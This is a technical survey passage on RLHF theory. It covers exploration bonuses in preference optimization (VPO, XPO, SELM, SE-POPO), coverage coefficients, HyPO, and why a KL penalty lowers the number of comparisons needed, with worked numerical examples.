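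Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the model towards responses with high scores, are more sensitive to old responses because their standard form assumes that responses come from the current model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that recent results with language models therefore fall slightly outside the proofs. The usual correction weights each old response by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that a few responses with very large ratios can then dominate an update. They lowered the learning rate whenever this happened and kept training stable with responses up to 128 steps old. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses convergence on old responses for a related method with a different weighting rule.

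Training on old data need not reduce performance. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a method designed for such data equalled or beat a standard policy-gradient method on competition maths and coding. However, all three studies scored responses on tasks such as maths instead of using preference comparisons.

The form of the KL term may matter too. *AsyncOPD* studies distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher, and finds that stale responses are a bigger problem for reverse KL than for forward KL, because reverse KL averages over the student's own responses. The penalty in J also averages over the trained model's responses, so a policy-gradient learner that estimates it from old samples may have the same problem.

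## 2024: Exploration added to the preference-training loss

The exploring algorithm of 2023 requires a measure of how uncertain its reward estimates are, which is easy to compute only when rewards are linear. With a neural network, the learner would have to find the highest and lowest rewards that a response gets from any network that fits the labels about equally well. This is a difficult optimization, and it must be repeated for each response. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) attributes the lack of deliberate exploration in earlier online methods to this difficulty. Training several reward models and measuring their disagreement approximates the uncertainty but multiplies the computation.

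In May 2024, three groups independently published almost the same workaround for the problem: VPO (Cen and colleagues), XPO (*Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues), and SELM (*Self-Exploring Language Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues). Each method adds one term to the DPO loss and avoids computing uncertainty.

### Optimism without a measure of uncertainty

An optimistic learner acts on the most favourable reward function that its data allow. If that view is right, it earns a high reward, and if it is wrong, the new labels correct it. In their simplest common form, the three methods choose the reward r that maximizes

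log-likelihood of the labels + alpha [J_r(pi_r) - J_r(pi_ref)].

Here J_r is the regularized value computed with r, pi_r is the Gibbs policy for r, and alpha sets the strength of the optimism. The bracket is the improvement of pi_r over the reference policy, as measured with r. Without the subtraction, the learner could increase the bonus without limit by adding a constant to every reward, since this would not change the fit to the preference labels. Cen and colleagues prevent this by requiring rewards to average zero under a fixed "calibration policy", which gives the same formula when that policy is the reference policy.

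The shortfall identity turns the bracket into something a developer can compute. Under reward r, the reference policy falls short of pi_r by exactly

beta KL(pi_ref || pi_r) = beta E_ref[log pi_ref(a | x)] - beta E_ref[log pi_r(a | x)],

where E_ref averages over prompts and the reference policy's responses. Only the last term depends on r. The promised improvement is therefore large when pi_r gives the reference policy's responses a low probability. After DPO's substitution of a policy for the reward, the learner minimizes

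DPO loss + alpha beta E_ref[log pi(a | x)],

and it needs only samples from the reference model to estimate the extra term.

In the three-response example with beta = 0.5, suppose the learner knows that the first two rewards are 0 and 0.5 but has never seen the third response, whose reward could be anything from 0 to 1. The labels fit every value in that range equally well. If the learner guesses 0, the Gibbs policy gives the third response 13% of the time and the predicted improvement is 0.058. A guess of 1 raises these to 53% and 0.164. The extra term selects the guess of 1, so the learner tries the third response often and soon finds out whether the guess was right.

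The term can also have the opposite effect. If the third reward could be as low as -1, guessing -1 would imply an improvement of 0.197, because the reference policy gives that response 20% of the time and a new policy could gain a lot by avoiding it. The learner would then give it only 2% of the time. The term favors a large improvement over the reference policy whether it comes from giving good new responses or from avoiding bad old ones.

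Li, Oh and Li (2025) make a stronger criticism in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*. They prove that a bonus equal to the best regularized value leaves the set of resulting policies unchanged. But their lemma omits the subtraction (centring) that VPO and SELM use, so it does not apply to the loss above, which does change the policy in the example.

### XPO step by step

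XPO begins with the reference policy and no data. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw a prompt, then sample one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy.
2. Get a label for the pair and add it to the dataset.
3. Choose the next policy by minimizing the DPO loss on all comparisons so far, plus alpha times the sum of log pi(a | x) over all the reference responses drawn so far.

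XPO's alpha absorbs the factor beta. After T rounds, the algorithm outputs the best of its policies, which a developer can pick with validation data. With alpha = 0, XPO is online DPO except that one response in each pair comes from the reference policy.

The choice of pairs follows from an exact equation. Write r_hat for the current policy's implicit reward, beta log(pi / pi_ref). Then

J(pi_opt) - J(pi) = beta E_ref[log pi - log pi_opt] + E_pi[r_hat - r] - E_ref[r_hat - r].

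The first term on the right is positive only when the current policy gives the reference responses a higher average log-probability than the optimal policy does, which XPO's extra term penalizes. The last two terms measure the error in the implicit reward gap between a response from the current policy and one from the reference policy. XPO labels such pairs, so a policy that is poor because of this error also generates the comparisons that reveal the error.

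Xie and colleagues warn that sampling both responses from the current policy can stop the algorithm from exploring properly when beta is small. They still sampled both this way in their language-model experiments, so the theorem does not cover the modest gains over DPO that they report.

### Coverability and the three bounds

A new policy can keep producing responses that the data do not cover, and each time the implicit reward may be wrong. Xie and colleagues limit how often this can happen with a quantity called coverability. It is the smallest number C_cov for which some distribution mu satisfies

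pi(a | x) <= C_cov mu(a | x)

for every policy in the learner's class, every prompt and every response. The learner never has to find mu or sample from it.

For a single prompt, C_cov is the sum over responses of the highest probability that any policy in the class gives that response. If the class contains only the reference policy and the optimal policy from the three-response example, C_cov is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.529 = 1.329. A class of N policies has coverability at most N. The ratio to the reference policy can be much larger because it measures coverage by that one distribution, while coverability uses the best distribution available.

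Up to constants and logarithmic factors, XPO's final policy falls short of the optimum by at most

(V + R) e^(2R) times the square root of C_cov log N / T.

R is the range of the rewards, N is the number of policies in the class, and V limits the size of the policies' implicit rewards. Xie and colleagues expect V to be no larger than about R for policies built from reward functions. The number of comparisons therefore grows as 1/epsilon^2, with no factor exponential in 1/beta.

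The bounds for the other two methods do contain such a factor. VPO draws both responses from its current policy. For linear rewards with weights of size at most C, its regularized regret is at most about exp(2C + C/beta) times the square root of kappa d T, where kappa is the largest ratio of the calibration policy to the reference policy. Zhang and colleagues added a theorem to the second version of their paper, which they proved with the technique from XPO. The theorem's bound contains the exponential of the largest log-ratio between a policy and the reference policy, and this log-ratio can reach 1/beta when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

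The table gives the exponential factor in each bound when the rewards span a range of 1, which makes C = 0.5 for VPO. The smaller beta is realistic, because *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) notes that OpenAI's InstructGPT worked best with a beta of 0.01 to 0.02.

| Method | Factor in the bound | At beta = 0.1 | At beta = 0.02 |
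|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | e^(2R) | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| VPO | exp(2C + C/beta) | 403 | 2 x 10^11 |
| SELM | exp(1/beta) | 22,000 | 5 x 10^21 |

The number of comparisons grows with the square of these factors, but they are upper limits, so a method can do better. In 50 runs of a simulated bandit with ten responses, VPO with a well-chosen alpha accumulated, on average, slightly more regret than plain maximum likelihood in the first 100 iterations but less in the long run.

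SELM's theorem also applies to a different algorithm from the one Zhang and colleagues ran. In their experiments, an AI ranker compares one new response with two logged ones, and the newest model becomes the reference after each iteration, which weakens the effective penalty.

All three theorems assume that the learner finds the exact minimum of its loss. XPO's loss is easy to write down and differentiate, but Xie and colleagues point out that the exploration term makes it non-convex, even for log-linear policies, so training can stop at a poor solution. They expect the optimization to get harder as beta falls, and exploration is most useful when beta is small.

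### A better response that online DPO never tries

Xie and colleagues justify the extra term with a small example. One prompt has two responses, with rewards 1 and 0.5. The reference policy gives the better response with probability exp(-c/beta), where c is at most 1/8, and the learner can choose only between the reference policy and the optimal one.

Online DPO starts from the reference policy and draws both responses from it. Both are almost always the worse response. The DPO loss for a response compared with itself is log 2 whatever the policy, so the label doesn't distinguish the two candidate policies. If the learner breaks the tie in favour of the reference policy, it samples from that policy again in the next round, almost always with the same result. With probability at least 1/e, every policy it learns stays at least 1/8 below the optimum for the first 0.5 exp(1/(8 beta)) rounds,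 which is about 260 rounds at beta = 0.02 and 134,000 at beta = 0.01.

XPO would almost certainly switch to the optimal policy after one round. That policy rarely gives the worse response when beta is this small, so the term alpha log pi(a | x) breaks the tie in favour of the optimal policy. Coverability is at most 2 here because there are only two policies.

This deliberately extreme example depends on the tie-breaking rule, and a learner that broke ties at random would soon try the optimal policy. But it shows that fresh comparisons alone do not guarantee exploration. It is also consistent with later guarantees for greedy sampling, because the logarithmic regret bound that Wang and colleagues prove for Bradley-Terry labels still contains the factor e^(2/beta).

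### Why lopsided comparisons reveal so little

XPO's bound has no exponential in 1/beta, but it keeps e^(2R), where R is the reward range. The square of this factor is about 55 at R = 1, 5 x 10^8 at R = 5 and 2 x 10^17 at R = 10. A large R is realistic because, on any question with one correct answer, that answer should beat a wrong one almost every time.

The cause is the flatness of the logistic function at large reward gaps, which also produced the factor 1/gamma^2 in the 2023 bound. The weaker response wins about 0.7% of comparisons at a gap of 5 and about 0.005% at a gap of 10. To turn an error in the estimated win probability into an error in the reward gap z, the learner divides by the slope, sigma(z)(1 - sigma(z)). The slope shrinks roughly like e^(-z), from 0.25 at a gap of zero to 0.0066 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10. An error of 0.001 in the win probability therefore means an error of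 0.004 in the reward gap between equal responses, but 0.15 at a gap of 5. At a gap of 10, the same error is 22 times the weaker response's chance of winning, so the estimate gives almost no information about the size of the gap.

In the Bradley-Terry model, the slope of the win probability depends on the gap between the rewards of the two responses being compared, not on the range of all rewards. Xie and colleagues nevertheless describe exponential dependence on the reward range as an intrinsic feature of the model. Suppose a learner wants to know which of two responses is better, and their rewards are 9 and 10. Against a third response with reward 0, they win 99.988% and 99.995% of the time, and telling them apart takes tens of thousands of comparisons. Against one with reward 9, they win 50% and 73% of the time, and a few dozen comparisons can be enough.

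### Stronger opponents: SE-POPO

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this observation to remove the exponential factor. Its algorithm, SE-POPO, divides training into about R intervals. Within each interval, one response comes from the current policy and the other from a fixed "sampler". The first sampler is the reference policy, and the policy learned by the end of each interval becomes the sampler for the next.

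Chen and colleagues also change the bonus to reward a high estimated probability of beating the sampler instead of a high regularized value. The learner can estimate win probabilities accurately even where the logistic curve is flat, so a bound on the shortfall in win probability needs no exponential factor. To convert this into a bound on reward, they prove that if a response's reward exceeds its opponent's by at most 1, its shortfall in reward is at most 20R times its shortfall in win probability against that opponent.

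The reference policy may be too weak for this condition to hold. But if the best response beats the sampler almost every time, a policy with nearly the same win probability must also beat it far more than half the time, and must therefore have a noticeably higher reward. Each interval improves the sampler by at least a constant amount until it is good enough for the conversion. The whole procedure needs about

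d R^7 log N / epsilon^2

comparisons, where N now counts the reward functions in the class. At R = 10, R^7 is ten million, against 2 x 10^17 for the squared exponential in XPO's bound.

The theorem behind this improvement measures unregularized reward and requires beta to shrink faster than 1/√T. With 10,000 rounds per interval, beta must be well below 0.01, so the result does not describe training with a fixed penalty. The main theorem also assumes that win probabilities are linear in known features, which fits poorly with the logistic curve of Bradley-Terry, although an appendix extends the result to more general classes.

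Chen and colleagues tested the choice of opponent separately, using iterative DPO. After the third round, the model won 91.2% of comparisons with the starting model when both training responses came from the current policy, and 89.4% when one came from the reference policy. After the second round, the two versions were almost equal. The third-round difference fits the theory but is small. The average rewards reported for the same test contradict the paper's description of them, so they can't be used as evidence. SE-POPO itself had a win rate of 73.3% on held-out prompts, compared with 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for iterative DPO.

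The language-model version also simplifies the bonus. Estimating it properly requires new samples from the policy throughout training, which Chen and colleagues found too slow, so they kept only the part that lowers the probability of the sampler's responses. The resulting loss is much like XPO's, except that the opponent changes during training. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes later work that also optimizes preference regret to avoid the exponential factor.

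### Comparing each policy with the previous one

Li and Yan asked whether the exponential factors in the 2024 bounds come from loose proofs or from the algorithms themselves. They found examples in which the algorithms fail for an exponentially long time.

Their example for VPO has three responses with rewards 1, 0 and 0, a uniform reference policy, and a calibration policy that gives the best response more than half the time. If the first comparison leaves out the best response, VPO's bonus pushes that response's estimated reward to the bottom of the allowed range, because that maximizes the estimated improvement over the calibration policy. VPO then almost never samples the best response, and comparing the other two cannot correct the mistake. With probability at least 0.16, the policy stays at least 0.5 below the optimum for 0.5 exp(R/beta) rounds, or about 11,000 when R = 1 and beta =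 0.1. The example depends on an unfavorable calibration policy, so it does not show that VPO fails with a better one.

The other example applies to methods that compare every new response with one from the reference policy, as XPO's theorem requires. The rewards are 0, R and R - 2, and the reference policy nearly always gives the worst response. Both good responses beat it almost every time, so the learner cannot tell which is better and splits its probability evenly between them. At beta = 0.1 and R = 10, the shortfall identity gives a shortfall of about 0.93. Li and Yan prove that with probability at least 1/64, a shortfall of at least 0.01 lasts for up to 0.5 e^R rounds if the reference policy gives the good responses rarely enough. So at least part of the exponential dependence on reward range is real for methods that choose pairs this way.

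Their own algorithm compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. The bonus also changes every round, and favours rewards that allow a large improvement over the current policy rather than over a fixed one. The opponents improve as the policies do, without the separate intervals used in SE-POPO.

The regularized regret is at most about

tau + kappa^beta T^((beta + 1)/(beta + 2)),

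times a polynomial in the number of responses, the reward range and log T. The constants tau and kappa describe how well the reference policy matches human preferences: when people prefer one response to another by odds of at least tau to 1, the reference policy may give the worse response at most kappa times as often as the better one. A badly matched reference policy does little harm when the penalty is weak. With kappa = 1,000,000 and beta = 0.1, for example, kappa^beta is only about 4.

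In exchange, regret grows faster with T than in the 2024 bounds. Averaging over rounds gives a sample complexity of about 1/epsilon^(2 + beta), which is 1/epsilon^2.1 at beta = 0.1 and 1/epsilon^3 at beta = 1. Li and Yan conjecture that any algorithm that avoids the exponential factors must have a slower rate of this kind. SE-POPO's penalty vanishes as training goes on, and Li and Yan's rate also returns to the usual square root of T when beta = 0, so SE-POPO is not a counterexample.

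Their theorem covers a single prompt and treats every response as a separate arm, so its bound grows polynomially with the number of responses. The bound is therefore too large to be useful for a language model with 10^470 possible responses. A useful guarantee would require extending the theorem to rewards that generalize from one response to another.

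## 2024: Coverage, or how well the starting model's responses inform the learner

Exploration is most valuable when the starting model rarely gives the best responses. If it gives them fairly often, a learner can find them in ordinary samples, without an exploration bonus. Coverage measures how much the learner can learn from those samples. Researchers define it in several ways, and a model can have good coverage by one definition and very poor coverage by another.

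### Coverage as a ratio of probabilities

Suppose a learner fits a reward model to labelled responses from the reference policy, and the model's average error on those responses is small. If a new policy gives some response 50 times as often as the reference policy, an error on that response counts 50 times as much in the average error. The simplest measure of coverage is therefore the largest value of pi(a | x) / pi_ref(a | x), and a smaller value means better coverage.

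Global coverage takes this maximum over all prompts, responses and policies. Some policy always gives the response that is rarest under the reference policy, so the maximum is 1 divided by that response's reference probability. In the three-response example, that is 1/0.2 = 5. For a language model that writes 100-token responses, it is at least 10^470, because the 10^470 possible responses share a total probability of 1 and at least one must therefore have a probability of 10^-470 or less.

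*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses a weaker condition, local coverage. It takes the maximum only over policies in a "KL ball", those whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most some radius, so the local ratio can never exceed the global one. The required radius depends on beta, because if rewards span a range of 1, the Gibbs policy of any such reward has a KL divergence of at most 1/beta from the reference policy.

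The ratio can be very large even when the divergence is small, because the divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio over the policy's own responses. Suppose the reference policy gives some response with probability e^-30, or about one in 11 trillion. A policy that gives it 0.8% of the time can have a divergence of only 0.2, although the ratio is about 90 billion. Probabilities as small as e^-30 are ordinary for whole responses. A 100-token response has about that probability if the model gives each token a probability of 0.74. Song and colleagues warn that the ratio within a KL ball can be exponentially large, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) gives the same warning.

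### The limit on Gibbs policies

The limit is much tighter for Gibbs policies. If rewards are between 0 and 1, a Gibbs policy gives any response, however rare, at most exp(1/beta) times the probability that the reference policy gives it.

The limit is often loose. The exact ratio is exp(r(a)/beta)/Z, which equals exp((r(a) - J_opt)/beta), where J_opt = beta log Z is the best regularized value. J_opt is at least the reference policy's average reward, so the ratios are smaller when the starting model is already good. In the three-response example at beta = 0.5, the third response's ratio is exp((1 - 0.514)/0.5), or about 2.6, while the general limit is 7.4.

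The table compares the limits for that third response and for a response with reference probability e^-30.

| KL coefficient | Radius of the KL ball | Largest ratio in the ball, reference probability 0.2 | Largest ratio in the ball, reference probability e^-30 | General limit for Gibbs policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 9 x 10^10 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 8 x 10^11 | 7.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 | 4 x 10^12 | 22,000 |
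| Any (all policies) | none | 5 | 1.1 x 10^13 | - |

In the three-response example, no policy has a divergence above 1.609, so at beta = 0.5 the ball contains every policy and local coverage is no better than global coverage. Restricting policies to the ball barely improves coverage of the rare response at any of these settings.

The Gibbs limit does not guarantee that the learner will find a good response. Suppose one response has reward 1, all others have reward 0, and the reference policy produces the good one about once in 11 trillion samples. At beta = 0.5, the optimal policy produces it only about 7 times in 10 trillion, so missing it barely lowers the regularized value. At beta = 0.02, the optimal policy produces it nearly always, and a learner that misses it falls 0.4 short in regularized value. Kim and colleagues put the usual range of beta at 0.01 to 0.1, where exp(1/beta) falls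 from about 3 x 10^43 to 22,000.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the KL penalty is too weak to stop a policy from exploiting errors in a reward learned from a fixed dataset. The paper adds a chi-squared penalty, which averages the probability ratio rather than its logarithm. The optimal policy's ratio is then at most about 1 + 1/beta. At beta = 0.1, this limit is 11, compared with 22,000 under the KL penalty alone. With a suitable beta, the paper's modified DPO can compete with any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly.

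### Why offline DPO needs global coverage

Song and colleagues used global and local coverage to separate offline DPO from what they call online RLHF. In the latter, the learner samples new responses during training and scores them with a reward model, but all the human comparisons come from a fixed dataset.

The counterexample has one prompt and three responses. The reference policy gives only two of them, so the dataset never contains the third. Suppose DPO learns implicit rewards that are 0.01 too low for both of the first two responses. At beta = 0.1, this multiplies each of their probabilities by exp(-0.1), so they add up to only 0.905. The remaining 9.5% has to go to the third response. Since the reference policy never gives that response, the divergence is infinite and J is minus infinity. More labels would not correct the error, because the error doesn't change the gap between the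 first two responses' rewards.

A language model normally gives every possible response some probability, so the divergence would be finite, but the problem remains in a milder form. If the reference policy gives the third response with probability e^-30 and all three true rewards are equal, the same error of 0.01 lowers the regularized value by about 0.25.

Online RLHF avoids this failure because its reward model gives bounded scores, which developers can enforce by clipping. Bounded scores limit the divergence of the resulting policy, so local coverage is enough. Up to constants, the two guarantees are

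DPO: shortfall <= (global ratio) x (reward error),

online RLHF: shortfall <= (local ratio) x (reward error),

where the reward error is the root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses. Song and colleagues acknowledge that online RLHF would also fail in their example if the reward model could give the third response an unlimited score. The separation therefore depends on bounded scores as well as on fresh samples. They also leave open whether online RLHF really needs local coverage or could manage with less.

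### HyPO

DPO controls the model's distance from the reference policy only through the responses in the dataset. To remedy this, Song and colleagues propose Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which adds a penalty for distance from the reference policy, measured on the model's own responses. Each update computes the DPO loss on logged pairs, then samples new responses from the current model and lowers the probability of those it gives much more often than the reference policy does. Unlike the hybrid learner of 2023, HyPO needs no labels for its new responses.

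They tested it on TL;DR, a summarization dataset, with two sizes of the Pythia language model. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Model | Method | GPT-4 win rate | Reward-model score | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 0.16 | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 0.37 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 2.43 | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 2.51 | 49.0 |

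HyPO stayed closer to the reference policy and won more often, but its win rate was still below published results for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that uses a separate reward model.

The gains were smaller for general chat. The researchers trained only the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn chat questions, DPO lowered the model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it nearly unchanged at 8.09.

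The divergences in the summarization test are far too large for the theorem to be useful. An average log-ratio of 27 means that, for at least some responses, the ratio is e^27 or more, about 5 x 10^11. Multiplying any realistic reward error by that number gives a bound that rules nothing out. HyPO's results support penalizing the model's own responses, but the bound cannot explain the size of the gains.

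### Coverage of rewards instead of responses

Probability ratios treat every response as unrelated to the others, although labels on common responses can also show how good a rare one is. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, measure coverage at the level of reward functions. Let Delta(x, a) be the difference between two reward functions in the learner's class. For preference data, their coefficient D^2 is the smallest number for which

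[Delta(x, a) - b(x)]^2 <= D^2 x (average variance of Delta under the reference policy)

for every such pair of functions, every prompt and every response. The shift b(x) removes a constant for each prompt, which comparisons cannot reveal. If D^2 is small, two reward functions that agree on the reference policy's usual responses must nearly agree on all the others.

Let z be the features of a response minus the average features of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt, and let Sigma be the average of z z^T under the reference policy. If rewards are linear, D^2 is at most the largest value of z^T Sigma^(-1) z. A reference policy can be designed to reduce this maximum to about d, the number of features, but an ordinary starting model is not guaranteed to do so.

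Suppose that rewards depend on a single feature. The reference policy gives one response with feature value 0 about half the time, another with value 1 about half the time, and a third with value 2 with probability e^-30. The average feature is 0.5 and its variance is 0.25, so D^2 is at most 1.5^2/0.25 = 9, while the global ratio is about 10^13. The learner can work out the third reward from the other two. If the three rewards were unrelated, D^2 would also be in the trillions.

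Zhao and colleagues point out that neither D^2 nor local coverage implies the other. For a single prompt, D^2 is always smaller than the global ratio. With many prompts it can be larger, because it also reflects how well the learner can apply labels from one prompt to another. With 1,000 equally likely prompts whose rewards are unrelated, D^2 is roughly 1,000 times what it would be for one. The feature-based coverage in Kim and colleagues' analysis of on-policy DPO is at most the largest probability ratio and may be much smaller. In Zhao and colleagues' 2024 theorems, D^2 determines a fixed initial number of comparisons, while local coverage multiplies the number needed to reach any given accuracy.

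Two simulations by Song and colleagues illustrate the value of shared features. In one, 100 responses shared 16 features, and the dataset contained comparisons among only 50 of the responses. The best response was not in the data, but both DPO and online RLHF made it more likely while making the preferred responses in the data less likely. In the other, 500 responses had unrelated rewards and the data covered half of them. DPO moved probability onto unseen responses, even though the data contained no information about which of those were good.

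### Estimating coverage by sampling

Nobody can compute a maximum over all the responses of a language model, so researchers sample responses and count the good ones. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, define response coverage as the average, over prompts, of

1 / (probability that the model gives an optimal response).

For each prompt, this is the expected number of samples until the first optimal response (5 in the three-response example). Because the definition groups all optimal responses together, a model can have excellent response coverage even if each exact wording of the right answer is extremely rare.

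Response coverage also predicts the success of best-of-n sampling. With an accurate reward, best-of-n fails to return an optimal response with probability at most (response coverage)/n. An inaccurate reward model complicates the measurement. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that any method for choosing responses with an imperfect reward model can fall short of a target policy by at least

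(1/4) x square root of C x (reward error),

where C is the target policy's average probability ratio. For C = 100 and a root-mean-square error of 0.1, that is 0.25. In their experiments on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy first rose with n and then fell, as best-of-n increasingly picked answers that the reward model overrated. A disappointing best-of-n result can therefore come from a poor reward model even when coverage is good.

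Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a finer measure called the coverage profile. For a threshold N, it is the fraction of a target policy's responses that are at least N times as likely under the target as under the model. For the optimal policy in the three-response example at beta = 0.5, it is 53% at N = 2 and zero at N = 3. They prove that a small value is necessary and sufficient for best-of-n to match the target with about N samples. The KL divergence is less informative because it averages over all responses, which can obscure a few that the model almost never gives. When they trained models on a synthetic graph-reasoning task, the divergence kept improving while coverage sometimes got worse, and the coverage profile better predicted success at large N. For ordinary text, the profile generally cannot be estimated because the target probabilities are unknown.

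### Standard tasks and hard ones

On standard tasks, pretrained models seem to cover good responses well. Zhao and colleagues support this with earlier findings that best-of-n sampling from the starting model rivals well-tuned PPO in open-ended chat and that repeated sampling solves most maths problems. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that base models already produce correct outputs within 128 or 1,024 attempts.

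The results are weaker on harder problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 49.8% of the MATH500 problems with one attempt and 95.4% with 256. On the 2025 AIME, a competition with 30 problems, it solved none with one attempt and 53.3% with 256. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved only 20% with 256. Both are small models from 2024, and newer ones do far better on these tests, but for every model some problems are at the edge of its ability.

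Even these figures may overstate coverage. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that when a model gets many attempts at numerical questions, pass@k partly measures lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 23% of the problems within 256 attempts, more than Llama did. The paper proposes counting a problem only if the model solves it in at least a chosen fraction of its attempts.

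If a model never solves a problem in 256 attempts, its success rate is probably below about 1%, but it could be one in 500 or one in a trillion. At one in 500, more sampling would be enough. At one in a trillion, the learner needs either deliberate exploration or features that carry over from easier problems. The theorems in *The Coverage Principle* do not show which case is typical, because Chen and colleagues assume that the pretraining data already contain good answers to the task.

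Training can also extend what a model covers. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning improved pass@128 only when pretraining had not covered the task heavily and the training problems were neither too easy nor too hard for the model. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reported gains over the base model on logic puzzles at both 7 and 32 billion parameters. On AIME, the larger trained model stayed ahead of its base model at every k, but the smaller one lost its lead at k = 64. Both studies trained models on problems with checkable answers, so they do not show how coverage changes when people or reward models judge open-ended responses.

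### Coverage can get worse during training

A model that starts with good coverage can lose it during training. Huang and colleagues (2026) construct a problem in which the starting model's response coverage is at most 6. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, makes the best response exponentially rare even as the average reward rises, and then needs exponentially many steps to recover. This happens even with exact gradients, so sampling noise is not the cause. A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent it, because reaching nearly the highest possible reward requires a very weak penalty.

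The bandit theorems avoid this problem by assuming a policy-improvement oracle. The oracle moves directly to a Gibbs policy, and the Gibbs policy of the true reward gives the highest-reward responses at least as often as the reference policy does. Gradient training doesn't guarantee this at intermediate steps. Huang and colleagues prove that a strong penalty prevents the collapse if the learner regularly resets the reference to its latest policy. With linear features, the number of samples and gradient steps then grows only polynomially with the starting model's response coverage. Their theorems assume that the learner observes rewards directly, and the resets give up the original goal of staying close to the starting model.

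## Late 2024: Why the penalty reduces the number of comparisons needed

The 2023 bound of Xiong and colleagues and the XPO bound of May 2024 both require about 1/epsilon^2 comparisons, the same dependence on epsilon as without a KL penalty. In November 2024, in the paper that introduced the coverage coefficient D^2, Zhao and colleagues proved that about 1/(beta epsilon) comparisons are enough when epsilon is small. The improvement comes from a tighter bound on how much value the learner loses when its reward estimate is slightly wrong, with the same kind of learner and labels as before.

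### The older bound: a loss proportional to the error

Suppose the learner fits a reward r_hat and uses its Gibbs policy, pi_hat. Write Delta(x, a) = r_hat(x, a) - r(x, a) for the error. Since pi_hat is the best policy for r_hat,

J(pi_opt) - J(pi_hat) <= E_pi_hat[Delta] - E_pi_opt[Delta].

The older argument, as Zhao and colleagues reconstruct it, then bounds the two averages separately. If no policy gives any response more than C times as often as the reference policy does, each average is at most C times the typical error on the reference policy's responses. After n comparisons that error is of order 1/sqrt(n), so the shortfall is at most about 2C/sqrt(n), and the learner needs about C^2/epsilon^2 comparisons.

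The separate bounds ignore that pi_hat and pi_opt are almost the same policy when Delta is small, so that the two averages nearly cancel.

### The sharper bound: a loss proportional to the squared error

To see how much cancels, fix one prompt and let pi_t be the Gibbs policy for the reward r + t Delta. As t goes from 0 to 1, pi_t moves from the optimal policy to the learned one. The shortfall of pi_t is beta KL(pi_t || pi_opt), and differentiating it with respect to t gives

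rate of change of the shortfall = (t / beta) Var_t(Delta),

where Var_t is the variance over responses drawn from pi_t. At t = 0 the rate is zero. J is flat at its maximum, so the first small step away from the optimum costs almost nothing, and later steps cost more. Adding up the steps gives

J(pi_opt) - J(pi_hat) = (1/beta) times the integral from 0 to 1 of t Var_t(Delta) dt,

which is approximately

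(1/(2 beta)) Var(Delta).

The integral formula is exact. The approximation holds when the errors are small compared with beta, because the variance hardly changes over the range of integration. With many prompts, both formulas hold after averaging over the prompts.

Zhao and colleagues use the mean value theorem instead. They bound the shortfall by 1/beta times the average squared error under a Gibbs policy whose reward lies between the true one and the estimate. For small errors this bound is at least about twice the true shortfall, but the factor does not affect the rate. The average squared error after n comparisons is of order 1/n, so the shortfall is of order 1/(beta n) and the learner needs about 1/(beta epsilon) comparisons. Halving epsilon doubles the number of comparisons instead of quadrupling it. A smaller beta raises the number because the same reward error then changes the Gibbs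 policy more.

### A check on three responses

If the learner underestimates the third reward by 0.2 in the three-response example at beta = 0.5, its estimates are 0, 0.5 and 0.8. Its policy then gives the responses probabilities of 0.217, 0.354 and 0.430, compared with 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529 under the optimal policy. The KL divergence between the two policies is 0.0198, and multiplying by beta gives a loss of 0.0099. The approximation is the variance of the error under the optimal policy, divided by 2 beta. The variance is 0.2^2 x 0.529 x 0.471 = 0.00997 and 2 beta is 1, so the approximate loss is also 0.00997.

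| Underestimate of the third reward | Exact loss in J | Variance / (2 beta) | Older bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0099 | 0.0100 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.1 |

Halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter, but it only halves the older bound. The older bound uses C = 5 because the reference policy gives its rarest response 20% of the time.

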